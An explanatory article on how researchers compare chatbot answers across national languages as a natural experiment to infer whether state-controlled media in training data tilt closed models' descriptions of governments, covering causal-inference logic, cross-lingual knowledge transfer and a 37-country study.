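# Using the overlap of languages and countries to infer how training data shapes closed AI models

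## What a natural experiment can show about a closed model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. They get most of their knowledge of the world from the text they are trained on, which the companies behind the leading models do not publish. A model is closed when the public can see neither its training data nor its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine every answer. Outsiders have to infer from a closed model's answers how the data shaped it, and the geography of languages gives them one way to do this. Most Vietnamese speakers live in Vietnam, whose government has a large say in what Vietnamese media publish. No single government has that much influence over English-language media. If a chatbot describes the Vietnamese government more favorably in Vietnamese than in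 English, the difference may come from what Vietnamese text contains.

The sociologist Hannah Waight and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude the same questions in Chinese and English, and both gave more positive answers about China's leadership and institutions in Chinese. They describe the work in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article that accompanied their 2026 paper in *Nature*. They also found a similar pattern across more than three dozen countries, and it was stronger where the media are less free. Their explanation is that governments that restrict the press also shape, perhaps unintentionally, the text that models learn from. But the developers may have tuned the Chinese answers differently, or Chinese phrasing may prompt more courteous replies. Inspecting the training data would help to decide between these explanations, but outsiders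 don't have access to it.

Access is also not improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the team had rewritten its indicators in between. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. One of the new indicators covers disclosure of the mix of languages in the data, which a comparison between languages would need. Releasing the weights does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose flagship models anyone could download, averaged 30.

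### From web pages to a chatbot

Developers build a model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the weights hold a compressed record of how people write about things. Phrasing that recurs often in the data tends to affect the weights more than phrasing that occurs once. The data includes little or no text from after a date called the training cutoff.

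Much of this text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, releases copies of billions of web pages, including their menus, spam and many duplicates. Research groups and companies make cleaned versions by sorting the pages by language and removing repeated passages and apparent junk. Some of these versions, such as C4 and the multilingual CulturaX, are public, so anyone can count how much of the Chinese portion comes from a given newspaper. But a public corpus is only a proxy for the data behind a closed model such as ChatGPT. The company that trains a closed model may start from the same archive, but it applies its own filters and adds books, licensed material and other text in undisclosed proportions.

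Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, which teaches it to decline some requests or to present several sides of a political dispute. Post-training can make an answer harder to trace back to the web because it can hide the effects of pretraining, and it may hide them more thoroughly in English than in Turkmen. It has also become more important. Wan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, has shifted attention away from pretraining on the internet.

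### The experiment that outsiders cannot run

The cleanest way to learn what a body of text did to a model would be to train the model twice, once with the text and once without it, hold everything else fixed, and put the same questions to both versions. Let Y stand for the outcome of interest, say the share of answers about a government that favor it. Then

effect of the text = Y(with) − Y(without).

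Social scientists and statisticians write causal effects of all kinds this way. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) uses Y(1) for the outcome under a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and explains that the difference is hard to measure because nobody observes both outcomes for the same case. A patient who took a drug, for example, can't also be observed not having taken it. If a closed model did learn from the text in question, anyone with an account can observe Y(with), but observing Y(without) requires a model that nobody has trained. The developer could in principle train that model, whereas a doctor can't create an untreated copy of a patient. But a second full training run is very expensive, and outsiders lack the data to attempt one.

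The word "without" is also ambiguous. Feder and colleagues list, as one assumption of causal inference, that the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. Training data without state-coordinated media (news that the state scripts or selects, whichever outlet publishes it) could mean the existing data with those articles deleted. It could also mean the data that would exist if the government had never controlled the press, which would include critical reporting that nobody was free to write. The second change could well have the larger effect. Waight and colleagues did something close to the reverse of deletion by adding state-coordinated documents to the training of a model with public weights. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model said yes before the additional training and no afterward. As they point out in the Good Authority article, recently added text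 influences a model more than text from earlier in training, so the size of such a change does not carry over to a commercial model.

When the training data are public, researchers can estimate an effect without retraining. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* for 32 models, BERT and its relatives, which are older and much smaller than today's models and fill in a missing word in a sentence. They tested whether such a model retrieves a fact, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, or just names the place that most often appears in the same sentence as him, which in their illustration is Chicago. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they could count how often names appeared together. For each subject, they compared the name that appeared with it most often to the second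 most frequent, using the same sentence template and adjusting for how often each pair occurred. The browser Safari, for example, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. Being the most frequent name raised the chance that the base version of BERT gave it as the answer by about 18.5 percentage points, over a set of prompts that deliberately included sentences where the answer should have been something else.

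Two of the checks by Elazar and colleagues also matter for closed models. They repeated the calculation on models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, and the effect of the most frequent companion was within half a point of zero. In 25 copies of BERT, trained on the same data from different random starting points, the effect averaged 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance in a single training run could not explain it. But the estimate depends on what they call a "strong and untestable assumption", that they had observed everything that affects both the word counts and the answers. The method also requires access to the training data. RoBERTa's data were not public, so they trained their own version on BERT's data and studied that instead.

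### Comparisons that nobody arranged

Researchers cannot retrain a closed model or count what is in its training data, so they have to rely on variation that arose for other reasons. A natural experiment is a comparison built on such variation, which may resemble random assignment. In *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science*, Crasnow (2015) describes a design in which circumstances outside the researcher's control expose some cases to an intervention and not others. The division is "as-if random" when nothing that sorted the cases into groups could itself affect the outcome.

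The danger is a confound, a factor that varies with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum where posts carry a male icon unless the author changes it. If only experienced users change it, and experienced users also write posts that people like more, then posts with a female icon will get more likes even if no reader cares about the icon. Assigning icons at random would remove this problem, because a user's experience would no longer affect which icon a post carries. In a natural experiment, researchers don't control the assignment, so they have to argue that a confound doesn't explain the result.

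Researchers disagree about how good the argument for comparing the groups in a natural experiment must be. Titiunik (2021), in *Natural Experiments*, contrasts two studies that were both called natural experiments. In Texas, state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four. In Copenhagen, officials chose four of the city's 15 districts for a trial of local government because the four looked representative. Only the Texas study used a real lottery, while the Copenhagen study was at best similar to one. Titiunik holds that this is a difference in kind, because without a lottery the researcher does not know how likely each case was to land in its group and has to argue separately that the groups are comparable. Languages were not assigned to countries by lottery. The wars, migrations and school systems that tied a language to one state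 also shaped that state's politics, its wealth and how much its people write online.

A researcher can choose freely the language in which to ask a question, and can ask every question in both. What the researcher cannot choose is the text behind each language. Call the national language under study the target language. The observable gap between its answers and the English ones then splits into two parts:

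Y(target) − Y(English) = [Y(target, with) − Y(target, without)] + [Y(target, without) − Y(English)].

The first bracket is the effect of the state's text on answers in the target language. The second is any gap that would remain if that text had never entered the training data, whether from translation, habits of politeness or uneven post-training. Researchers can observe only the sum, so to attribute it to state media they must either assume that the second bracket is close to zero or measure it. They can try to measure it with a placebo comparison, which repeats the test where the suspected cause should have no effect. Any gap that still appears must have another source. Elazar and colleagues used the models with random weights for this purpose. For languages, researchers might ask about topics of no interest to the state's media, assuming that the other influences on the answers stay roughly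 the same.

The political scientist Thad Dunning, in *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012), proposes three tests for any study of this kind:

- Is the assignment plausibly random? For languages this comes down to whether anything besides the media separates a country with a controlled press from one with a free press.
- Are the statistical assumptions credible? A thousand answers from one model about one country are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence, since they all come from the same weights and the same body of text.
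- Is the variation relevant to the question? Among the threats here Dunning lists the bundling of treatments, where several things change together. A switch from English to Vietnamese changes the news sources along with the novels, the forums and the likely reader.

Crasnow stresses that a study that does well on one of these and badly on another may still have some value as evidence. The language comparison looks strongest on relevance, despite the bundling, because it concerns the commercial models that people use rather than a laboratory substitute. It is weakest on the randomness of the assignment.

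### West German television in East Germany

A study of East Germans shows how a natural experiment can work in favorable circumstances. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and many scholars assumed that the broadcasts had eroded support for the communist regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this assumption in *Opium for the Masses*, using differences in reception caused by geography. Most of the district of Dresden, in the southeast, got no signal because it was far from the western transmitters and blocked by hills. This was more informative than simply comparing viewers with non-viewers, since people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch.

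Kern and Hainmueller used a formerly classified survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the seven other districts. Kern and Hainmueller divided the difference in regime support between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched. This estimates Y(with) − Y(without) for people whose viewing depended on where they lived, about 62% of the sample. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupation, they found that television raised agreement with three statements of support for the regime by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, which they calculated as an increase of 11% to 15%. Support had differed very little between viewers and non-viewers in a direct comparison. Escapism is the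 explanation that best fits their evidence. Viewers were also clearly more satisfied with their leisure, and a few hours of western entertainment seem to have made life under the regime easier to bear.

The inference depends on Dresden being an ordinary district apart from its television reception. Kern and Hainmueller compared it with the other districts on 24 social and economic measures and found nothing unusual. They also looked at the state elections of 1946, which serve as a placebo test because nobody in the region had television yet. If Dresden had always been more hostile to the communists, the ruling party should have done worse there, but its share of the vote was close to average. Few people could have moved to get a signal, since East Germans changed county about once in a lifetime. Exit visa applications were consistent with the survey. Within the Dresden district, counties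 with no reception had 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year, against 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. The survey covered only young people in the late 1980s, so the result may not hold for older East Germans or for the 1960s.

Hills are a better instrument than languages because they are unrelated to politics. Kern and Hainmueller could also ask people what they watched, whereas researchers studying a closed model can't directly check whether the state's text reached it. Waight and colleagues therefore had to look for indirect evidence. They found that state-produced Chinese news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical public corpus derived from Common Crawl. According to the Good Authority article, they also got commercial models to reproduce memorized state-coordinated text.

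## How the language of a prompt draws on different training text

A chatbot uses the same weights to answer in Vietnamese and in English, and text in many languages shaped those weights. Comparing the two answers can reveal something about Vietnamese training text only if a Vietnamese prompt draws on that text more heavily than an English prompt does. Waight, Yang and colleagues make this assumption in *State media control influences large language models* and give two reasons for it. Earlier research had found weights that matter mainly for particular groups of languages, and in their own experiment, additional training on state-coordinated documents changed the model's answers most in Chinese.

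Models share some of what they learn across languages, and the evidence on how much they share differs between facts and opinions. If a model shared everything, its answers to the same question in two languages would match no matter what the state had published, whereas without any sharing, each answer would reflect only the training text in its own language.

### What languages have in common inside a model

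Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. Text in every language passes through the same layers, but languages share embeddings only where they share tokens. English and Vietnamese write the name Microsoft the same way, so they can share its tokens, whereas English and Chinese share few tokens. Chinese training text can therefore affect English answers through the layers, but has little effect through the embeddings.

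Early evidence suggested that shared tokens mattered most to how consistently a model answers across languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, had three models rank about ten possible answers to each of roughly 3,000 factual questions in 53 languages. They scored how well the rankings in any two languages agreed, whether or not the answers were correct. Agreement correlated with vocabulary overlap at 0.61 to 0.74, and with how closely related the languages are at only 0.28 to 0.40.

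They also edited the weights of one model so that, in English, it would name Microsoft rather than Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. After the edit, the false answer scored 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek, on a scale where the scores for the true and false answers add up to 1. Hungarian also uses the Latin alphabet, so sharing an alphabet was not enough for the edit to carry over. They tested only six facts, in a model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

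In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined the layers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it tasks with one obvious next word, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and converted each layer's state into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the first half of the layers, no sensible word stood out. Around the middle, the English word "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The researchers propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English than to other languages because English dominated the training. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English.

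Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied how such shared representations develop during pretraining. In BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public training checkpoints, they looked for neurons (single units within a layer) that respond to a concept such as "earthquake". For each of 200 concepts, they took the 500 most responsive neurons in each language. By the end of training, about a sixth of these were the same for any two languages, and the overlap was largest in the middle layers. When they switched on the earthquake neurons found with Spanish text and let the model write freely, it wrote about earthquakes in Spanish early in training, but mostly in English late in training.

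English therefore seems to serve partly as an intermediate representation. Waight and colleagues cite this as a reason to use English as the baseline. It also complicates their comparison, because a Chinese question that passes through layers shaped mostly by English text may get an answer with some of that text's slant.

### Facts cross poorly, opinions perhaps more easily

A model that shares concepts across languages may still make different claims in each. For example, it could use the same neurons for "election" in two languages but give different accounts of whether a particular election was fair.

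Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how well claims cross. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added documents stating them to the pretraining data of bilingual models. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all combinations. For two languages A and B they fitted

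accuracy in A = α + β(A)·N(A) + β(B)·N(B),

where N is the number of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio β(B)/β(A) is what one appearance in the other language is worth compared with one in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it was 1.9% for English and Russian and 0.9% for English and Arabic in models with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% for English and Arabic with 7 billion. At 0.9%, a thousand appearances in Arabic help an English answer about as much as nine in English.

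Gaber and colleagues attribute much of this separation to differences in tokens. When they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in how their tokens were numbered, no facts transferred between the copies. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, the ratio rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. However, these models had no post-training, and the facts were about obscure, invented things. A president's name appears in millions of documents in many languages, which gives a model far more chances to connect the languages.

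Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real facts in an experiment closer to the one that outsiders cannot run on a closed model. They continued training a small English model on Persian text after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. For the facts it got right in English, this model picked the right Persian answer from five options 39.9% of the time. With the full Persian text the figure was 59.7%, and deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it. The original English model, with no Persian training, reached 27.5%, so transfer from English contributed modestly.

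Transfer was weakest for local subjects, at 25.0% for people and things from the Persian-speaking world compared with 41.5% for globally known ones. The typical local subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, and the typical global subject appeared 196,000 times. By this logic, the language of the prompt should matter most for questions about domestic institutions and minor officials, and less for questions about a head of state whom English-language media cover daily.

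The barrier also exists in much larger models. *ECLeKTic* (2025) is a test built from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, so a model has probably learned each fact in a single language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) applied it and a similar test to five models with up to 235 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the original article, even though they almost always reasoned in English. Supplying the key name in its original spelling raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched, so part of the difficulty is matching two spellings of a name.

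In their analysis, asking in the article's own language gave no further significant advantage once script was accounted for. If this result carries over to politics, prompts in Vietnamese, Turkish and Polish, which all use the Latin alphabet, may draw on much the same knowledge as English prompts. This is a reason for caution when comparing national languages.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, found more support for the assumption. They gave about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions concerned a particular country's culture and others were general. Models tend to do better in English overall, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted this general advantage:

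knowledge gap = (local − English, on local questions) − (local − English, on general questions).

Each term estimates the model's ability, adjusted for how hard the questions are. The knowledge gap favored the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language, among them French, Dutch and Polish. The gap is unlikely to come from models guessing the user's country from the language, since the local questions named the country in both versions. Translation could explain some of it. The English versions of the local questions were translations, while the general questions came from a test first written in English. If translation makes questions less clear, it would increase the knowledge gap through both halves of the formula. However, native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions and discarded the poor ones.

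Asking about a region in its own language does not always produce a better answer than asking in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about particular regions, and each model got between 9.3% and 57.5% of them right in English but wrong in the original language. Evidently, either much of what a model has learned about a country is available in English, or the model handles the local language too poorly to use what it learned from text in that language.

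These tests all concern facts with a correct answer, whereas the comparison of governments concerns tone and judgment. Opinions may carry over between languages more than facts do. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, asked models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European questionnaires that help voters choose a party. In the six models whose answers were stable enough to analyze, the overall left–right position in German, French, Spanish and Italian did not differ significantly from that in English, though there were differences on environmental protection. The researchers then used English party manifestos to train two small models toward the left or the right, and the models' answers moved almost equally in all five languages.

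That is good evidence that a political slant can cross languages. But the five languages all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text, mostly from democracies. The slant also came from post-training, so it may spread more evenly across languages than a slant from news articles in a pretraining corpus. The slant that Waight and colleagues produced through extra training came from Chinese news and reached other languages unevenly.

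A model may also treat contradictions differently from omissions. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a benchmark of 12,000 questions, gives models passages from different language editions of Wikipedia. It reports that eight models generally used the edition that contained a fact when the other lacked it, but mostly followed the edition in the language of the question when the two contradicted each other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found a substantial bias toward the language of the prompt. Both studies concern documents given to a model with the question, as when a chatbot searches the web, rather than its training data. If training text works in a similar way, comparing a model's answers across languages would be better at detecting state media claims that contradict foreign sources than at detecting what state media leave out.

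### A simple model of mixing

A few lines of algebra show what partial mixing does to the comparison. The model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Let T be the tilt of the text in a language, with 0 for neutral and higher values for text that is kinder to the government. Let w be the weight that an answer in the target language gives to target-language text, and v the weight that an English answer gives to the same text. Then

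target-language answer = w·T(target) + (1 − w)·T(English)

English answer = v·T(target) + (1 − v)·T(English)

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

gap = (w − v)·(T(target) − T(English)).

Suppose that the target-language text has a tilt of 0.8 and English text a tilt of 0. With w = 0.6 and v = 0.1, the answers have tilts of 0.48 and 0.08. The gap is 0.4, half the true difference between the two bodies of text. Other weights give other results:

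| Degree of mixing | w | v | Target-language answer | English answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Some | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| More | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Complete | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

With complete mixing, the gap is zero even though the state's text has tilted every answer. A researcher who finds no difference between two languages therefore can't conclude that state media had no influence. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also deliberately remove the difference by translating prompts behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, and that the influence would remain.

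The comparison also misses any influence that has reached the English answers. In the row with some mixing, making the target-language text neutral would lower the target-language answer by 0.48 and the English answer by 0.08, but the gap shows only the difference between these two effects. In the row with more mixing, the target-language answer is the same and the English answer has four times the tilt, so the gap is less than half as large even though more people are getting slanted answers. State outlets that publish in English similarly shrink the gap, because they raise T(English) directly.

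The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. As long as w is larger than v, a positive gap means the target-language text is more favorable than the English text. But a gap of 0.4 could come from a difference of 0.8 between the texts with half of it lost to mixing, or from a difference of 0.4 with no mixing, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. The weights probably also vary between languages. If script matters as much as Bandarkar and colleagues found, w − v would be smaller for Vietnamese than for Georgian, and equally slanted media would produce a smaller gap in Vietnam.

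The algebra uses one tilt per language for all topics, but text about the ruling party may be far more slanted than text about the economy. It also has no term for the gap that would remain without the state's text.

### Whether stronger models mix languages more

Most of the evidence on facts suggests that stronger models rely only slightly less on the language of the question, if at all, even though their better grasp of meaning might be expected to reduce that reliance. Qi and colleagues found that a fivefold increase in parameters raised the average agreement between languages by only about 2 points. *INCLUDE-2.0* reports that larger open models are more accurate on general questions, but finds no reliable sign that the gap between English and other languages narrows. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still answer the same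 questions unevenly across languages.

Some earlier research concluded that larger models align languages spontaneously. Gaber and colleagues attribute the disagreement to measurement. A larger model learns more from every document, so its accuracy in each language rises even if the fraction of knowledge that transfers between languages stays the same. Their ratio adjusts for this. It was higher for the larger English–Arabic model than for the smaller one, but an appearance in the other language still lost more than 90% of its value. With the two copies of English, the larger model did no better than the smaller one.

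Larger models might even mix languages less. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that models develop common representations because they lack the capacity to store everything separately for each language. That constraint would be weaker in a larger model. However, Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same trends in a BLOOM model with 7 billion parameters as in the smaller one, and they did not test anything bigger.

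Waight and colleagues found larger differences in political answers from the larger commercial models. A language model compared pairs of answers about China and judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 68.8% of pairs from Claude Sonnet and 88.2% from Claude Opus, and in 72.6% from GPT-3.5 and 84.0% from GPT-4o. If size alone brought w and v together, the larger models would have shown smaller differences, not larger ones. But the models also differed in their training data and post-training, and a larger model may express the same slant more consistently, which would raise these percentages without any change in the weights.

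These four models are now several generations old, and newer ones usually reason before they answer. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the script barrier persisted in reasoning models, but training two of the models on a few hundred examples of careful thinking about how names change between scripts improved accuracy modestly, mostly on questions that crossed scripts. Developers have good commercial reasons to pursue such improvements, since customers expect the same facts in every language. A smaller gap between languages in a newer model could therefore mean that its developer has made its answers more consistent, while the state's text remains in the training data and influences the English answers more than before.

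## Comparing answers in 37 national languages with answers in English

A gap between Chinese and English answers about China fits the state-media explanation, but the two languages differ in many other ways, and comparing a single pair can't show which difference is responsible. Waight and colleagues therefore extended the comparison to 37 more countries in their study 6. If controlled media tilt the text that models learn from, models should describe a country more favorably in its own language than in English where the state controls the press, but not where the press is free. A quirk of one language couldn't produce that pattern across countries.

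### How the countries were chosen

A country had to pass three tests. One was that its main national language had to be among the 160 that a standard detection program finds in Common Crawl. Another was that at least 70% of the language's speakers worldwide had to live in the country, according to Ethnologue, a catalog of the world's languages. This share is called language exclusivity. Spanish fails this test because its speakers are spread across about 20 countries. Those countries have very different media, so a Spanish answer about Cuba would also draw on newspapers from Mexico and Spain.

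The third test was whether GPT-4o handled the language well enough. Waight and colleagues had it translate 108 of their English questions into the language and back, and used another model to measure how close in meaning the results were to the originals. This test can miss errors, because a model that consistently mistranslates a word may reverse its own mistake when translating back. It also doesn't measure how well the other models in the study write the language. The test probably removed languages with little text on the web, where Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest.

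They measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100, with higher scores for freer media. They averaged the 2022 and 2023 scores because the original models' training data ended by 2023.

| Press freedom | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | below 40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |
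| Difficult | 40 to 55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Problematic | 55 to 70 | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Satisfactory | 70 to 85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Good | 85 and above | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |

Russia, Iran and all the Arab states are missing, so the evidence about tightly controlled media comes from ten countries at most.

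### Questions, translations and judgments

Each country got about 134 questions. In a typical country, 84 of them are the same seven questions about each of 12 institutions, such as whether the legal system is fair or the central bank is corrupt. Another 15 are about the country as a whole, such as whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. The other 36 are about two leaders in power and two from the opposition, whom GPT-4o picked by authority or public profile. It found no opposition figures for Vietnam and Turkmenistan, and no incumbents for Haiti. Because more than 60% of the questions are about institutions, a country's result mostly reflects how a model describes that country's courts, parties and elections.

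In early 2025, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet every question in both English and the target language. GPT-4o then translated each answer into the other language. An AI judge compared each pair of answers twice, once with both in English and once with both in the target language, and each time chose the answer that reflected more positively on the country. The favorability rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge chose the target-language answer.

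Translation hides which language an answer came from, but each comparison then sets an original against a translation, and the judge may favor the original for its smoother prose. Judging each pair twice and averaging the results should roughly cancel any such bias, because the English answer is the original in one comparison and the target-language answer is the original in the other.

Averaging can't correct for a badly translated question, however. GPT-4o translated the questions for all four models. If it chose an Uzbek word for "authoritarian" that is milder than the English one, all four models got the milder question, and agreement among their answers would not be evidence against a translation error.

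### What each comparison removes

Let F(language, country) stand for how favorably a model describes a country when asked in a given language. The judge only picks a winner and doesn't measure F, but the notation makes the logic easier to follow. The basic comparison is

own-country gap = F(target, own country) − F(English, own country).

A model may praise Finland's courts in both Finnish and English because the courts work well and people everywhere write that they do. Taking the difference between the two languages' scores removes the effect of this general reputation. Without this step, the study would mostly show that models rate Finland more favorably than Turkmenistan.

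But the gap would also be positive if answers in a language were kinder about everything, for example out of politeness. As a placebo comparison, Waight and colleagues therefore asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages:

placebo gap = F(target, other country) − F(English, other country).

If answers in Vietnamese are more positive only because the language is more polite, they should be more positive about the United States too. Subtracting the placebo gap from the own-country gap would remove that general positivity. Waight and colleagues plot the two gaps side by side, which serves the same purpose less formally.

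Comparing countries with one another removes a third group of influences, those that affect the own-country gap equally everywhere. For example, models might infer a user's homeland from the language and answer tactfully about it. This would raise the own-country gap without raising the placebo gap, but if the tact were equally strong everywhere, it would raise the gap as much in Sweden as in Vietnam and so would not create a relationship with press freedom. A confound can mimic the effect of state media only if it specifically affects answers about a language's own country and grows stronger as press freedom falls.

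The results of the placebo questions were mostly consistent with the state-media explanation. The relationship between press freedom and favorability generally disappeared when the questions concerned the United States or China. However, answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favorable to China than answers in English. The placebo estimates are less precise than the main ones because each language had only 16 questions about the United States and 14 about China.

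The exception may arise because media in these countries cover China favorably, as their governments are on good terms with Beijing. That would be another effect of state media, similar to a result from the earlier Chinese–English study, in which the judge preferred the Chinese answers about Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons. Alternatively, models may describe authoritarian governments in general more favorably in these languages, for reasons unrelated to the local press.

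China is thus a poor placebo, because the suspected cause may affect answers about it. The United States isn't ideal either, because controlled media in some countries are hostile to it. Their coverage could cancel out a general politeness in the answers and produce a misleadingly reassuring 50%. A country that gets little attention from most governments' media, such as Uruguay, would make a cleaner test.

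### Results by level of press freedom

For all four original models, the judge chose target-language answers more often in countries with less press freedom, as predicted. In countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favorable in the two languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat harsher in the target language than in English. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition among media creates demand for negative news.

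For the GPT models, the slope is downward because answers are more favorable in the local language than in English where the press is controlled, and less favorable where it is free. A free press that criticizes its government more than foreigners do could produce some of this slope even if controlled media had no effect. This objection applies less to the Claude results because they level off near 50% where the press is freest.

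The English answers could also cause part of the slope. English-language writers may admire Scandinavia more than Scandinavians do, which would make the local answers look harsh by comparison. Waight and colleagues checked this by repeating the study on 30% of the questions, with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. They chose Spanish as relatively neutral and Chinese as a harder test, because Chinese state media also defend authoritarian governments abroad. That should make Chinese answers about a country like Turkmenistan more favorable and so shrink the gap with the local-language answers. The pattern held with both languages, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the reference.

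The Chinese check is probably more informative than the Spanish one. Weeber and colleagues found that models take much the same political positions in Spanish as in English, so replacing English with Spanish may not change much.

Questions about countries and institutions gave similar results, but questions about leaders gave much smaller differences between free and unfree countries. The Claude models stayed close to 50% throughout, which Waight and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures. The choice of leaders may also have contributed, since in most countries half of them belong to the opposition. State media have little reason to praise these people. The judge also had to decide how each answer reflected on the country, which is unclear when the answer praises a dissident. Analyzing incumbents and opposition leaders separately would be a sharper test.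 If state media are the cause, target-language answers in unfree countries should be more favorable than English ones about incumbents and less favorable about their opponents.

The choice of press-freedom measure seems to matter little. The World Press Freedom Index also covers economic conditions and the safety of journalists, so a country can score badly for reasons other than state control. At a referee's suggestion, Waight and colleagues tried five measures from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that codes countries' political systems with the help of experts:

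- legal limits on the state's power to remove online content
- how often the government blocks political information online
- the government's technical capacity to block it
- freedom of expression
- how far the media deliver a single political doctrine.

The results were consistent with the original ones, though weaker for technical capacity. Waight and colleagues had expected this, because a country like Haiti has little ability to censor the internet but still has limited media freedom. These checks make it unlikely that the finding depends on how one organization scores the press. They can't separate the effect of the press from that of other features of authoritarian rule, since countries that censor the news usually also restrict opposition parties, courts and universities.

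### Newer models

The team has since repeated the study on newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, on the team's website, covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two DeepSeek models and two versions of Grok. The Good Authority article features GPT-5.5, then the latest model behind ChatGPT. GPT-5.5's answers in a country's own language again favored those in power more in countries with less open media.

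Solomon Messing's post *state media llm* (2026), about the replication he built with his co-authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorability in current models. Favorability therefore tends to be higher where the press is less free, and differences in press freedom statistically account for about 79% of the variation in favorability between countries. The calculation covers 38 countries because it includes China, whose figure comes from a separate audit with its own questions.

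The replication drops any question that the model refused in either language, whereas the original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer. Refusals usually lose to an answer with some substance. If a model declined to assess Turkmenistan's leaders in English but answered in Turkmen, the Turkmen answer would tend to win, regardless of what Turkmen newspapers had written. The pattern remained without those questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain it in the newer models.

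Dropping refusals tends to remove the most sensitive questions. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's results cover a much narrower set of topics. The program that detects refusals looks for typical phrases in Chinese and English, so it may miss some refusals in other languages.

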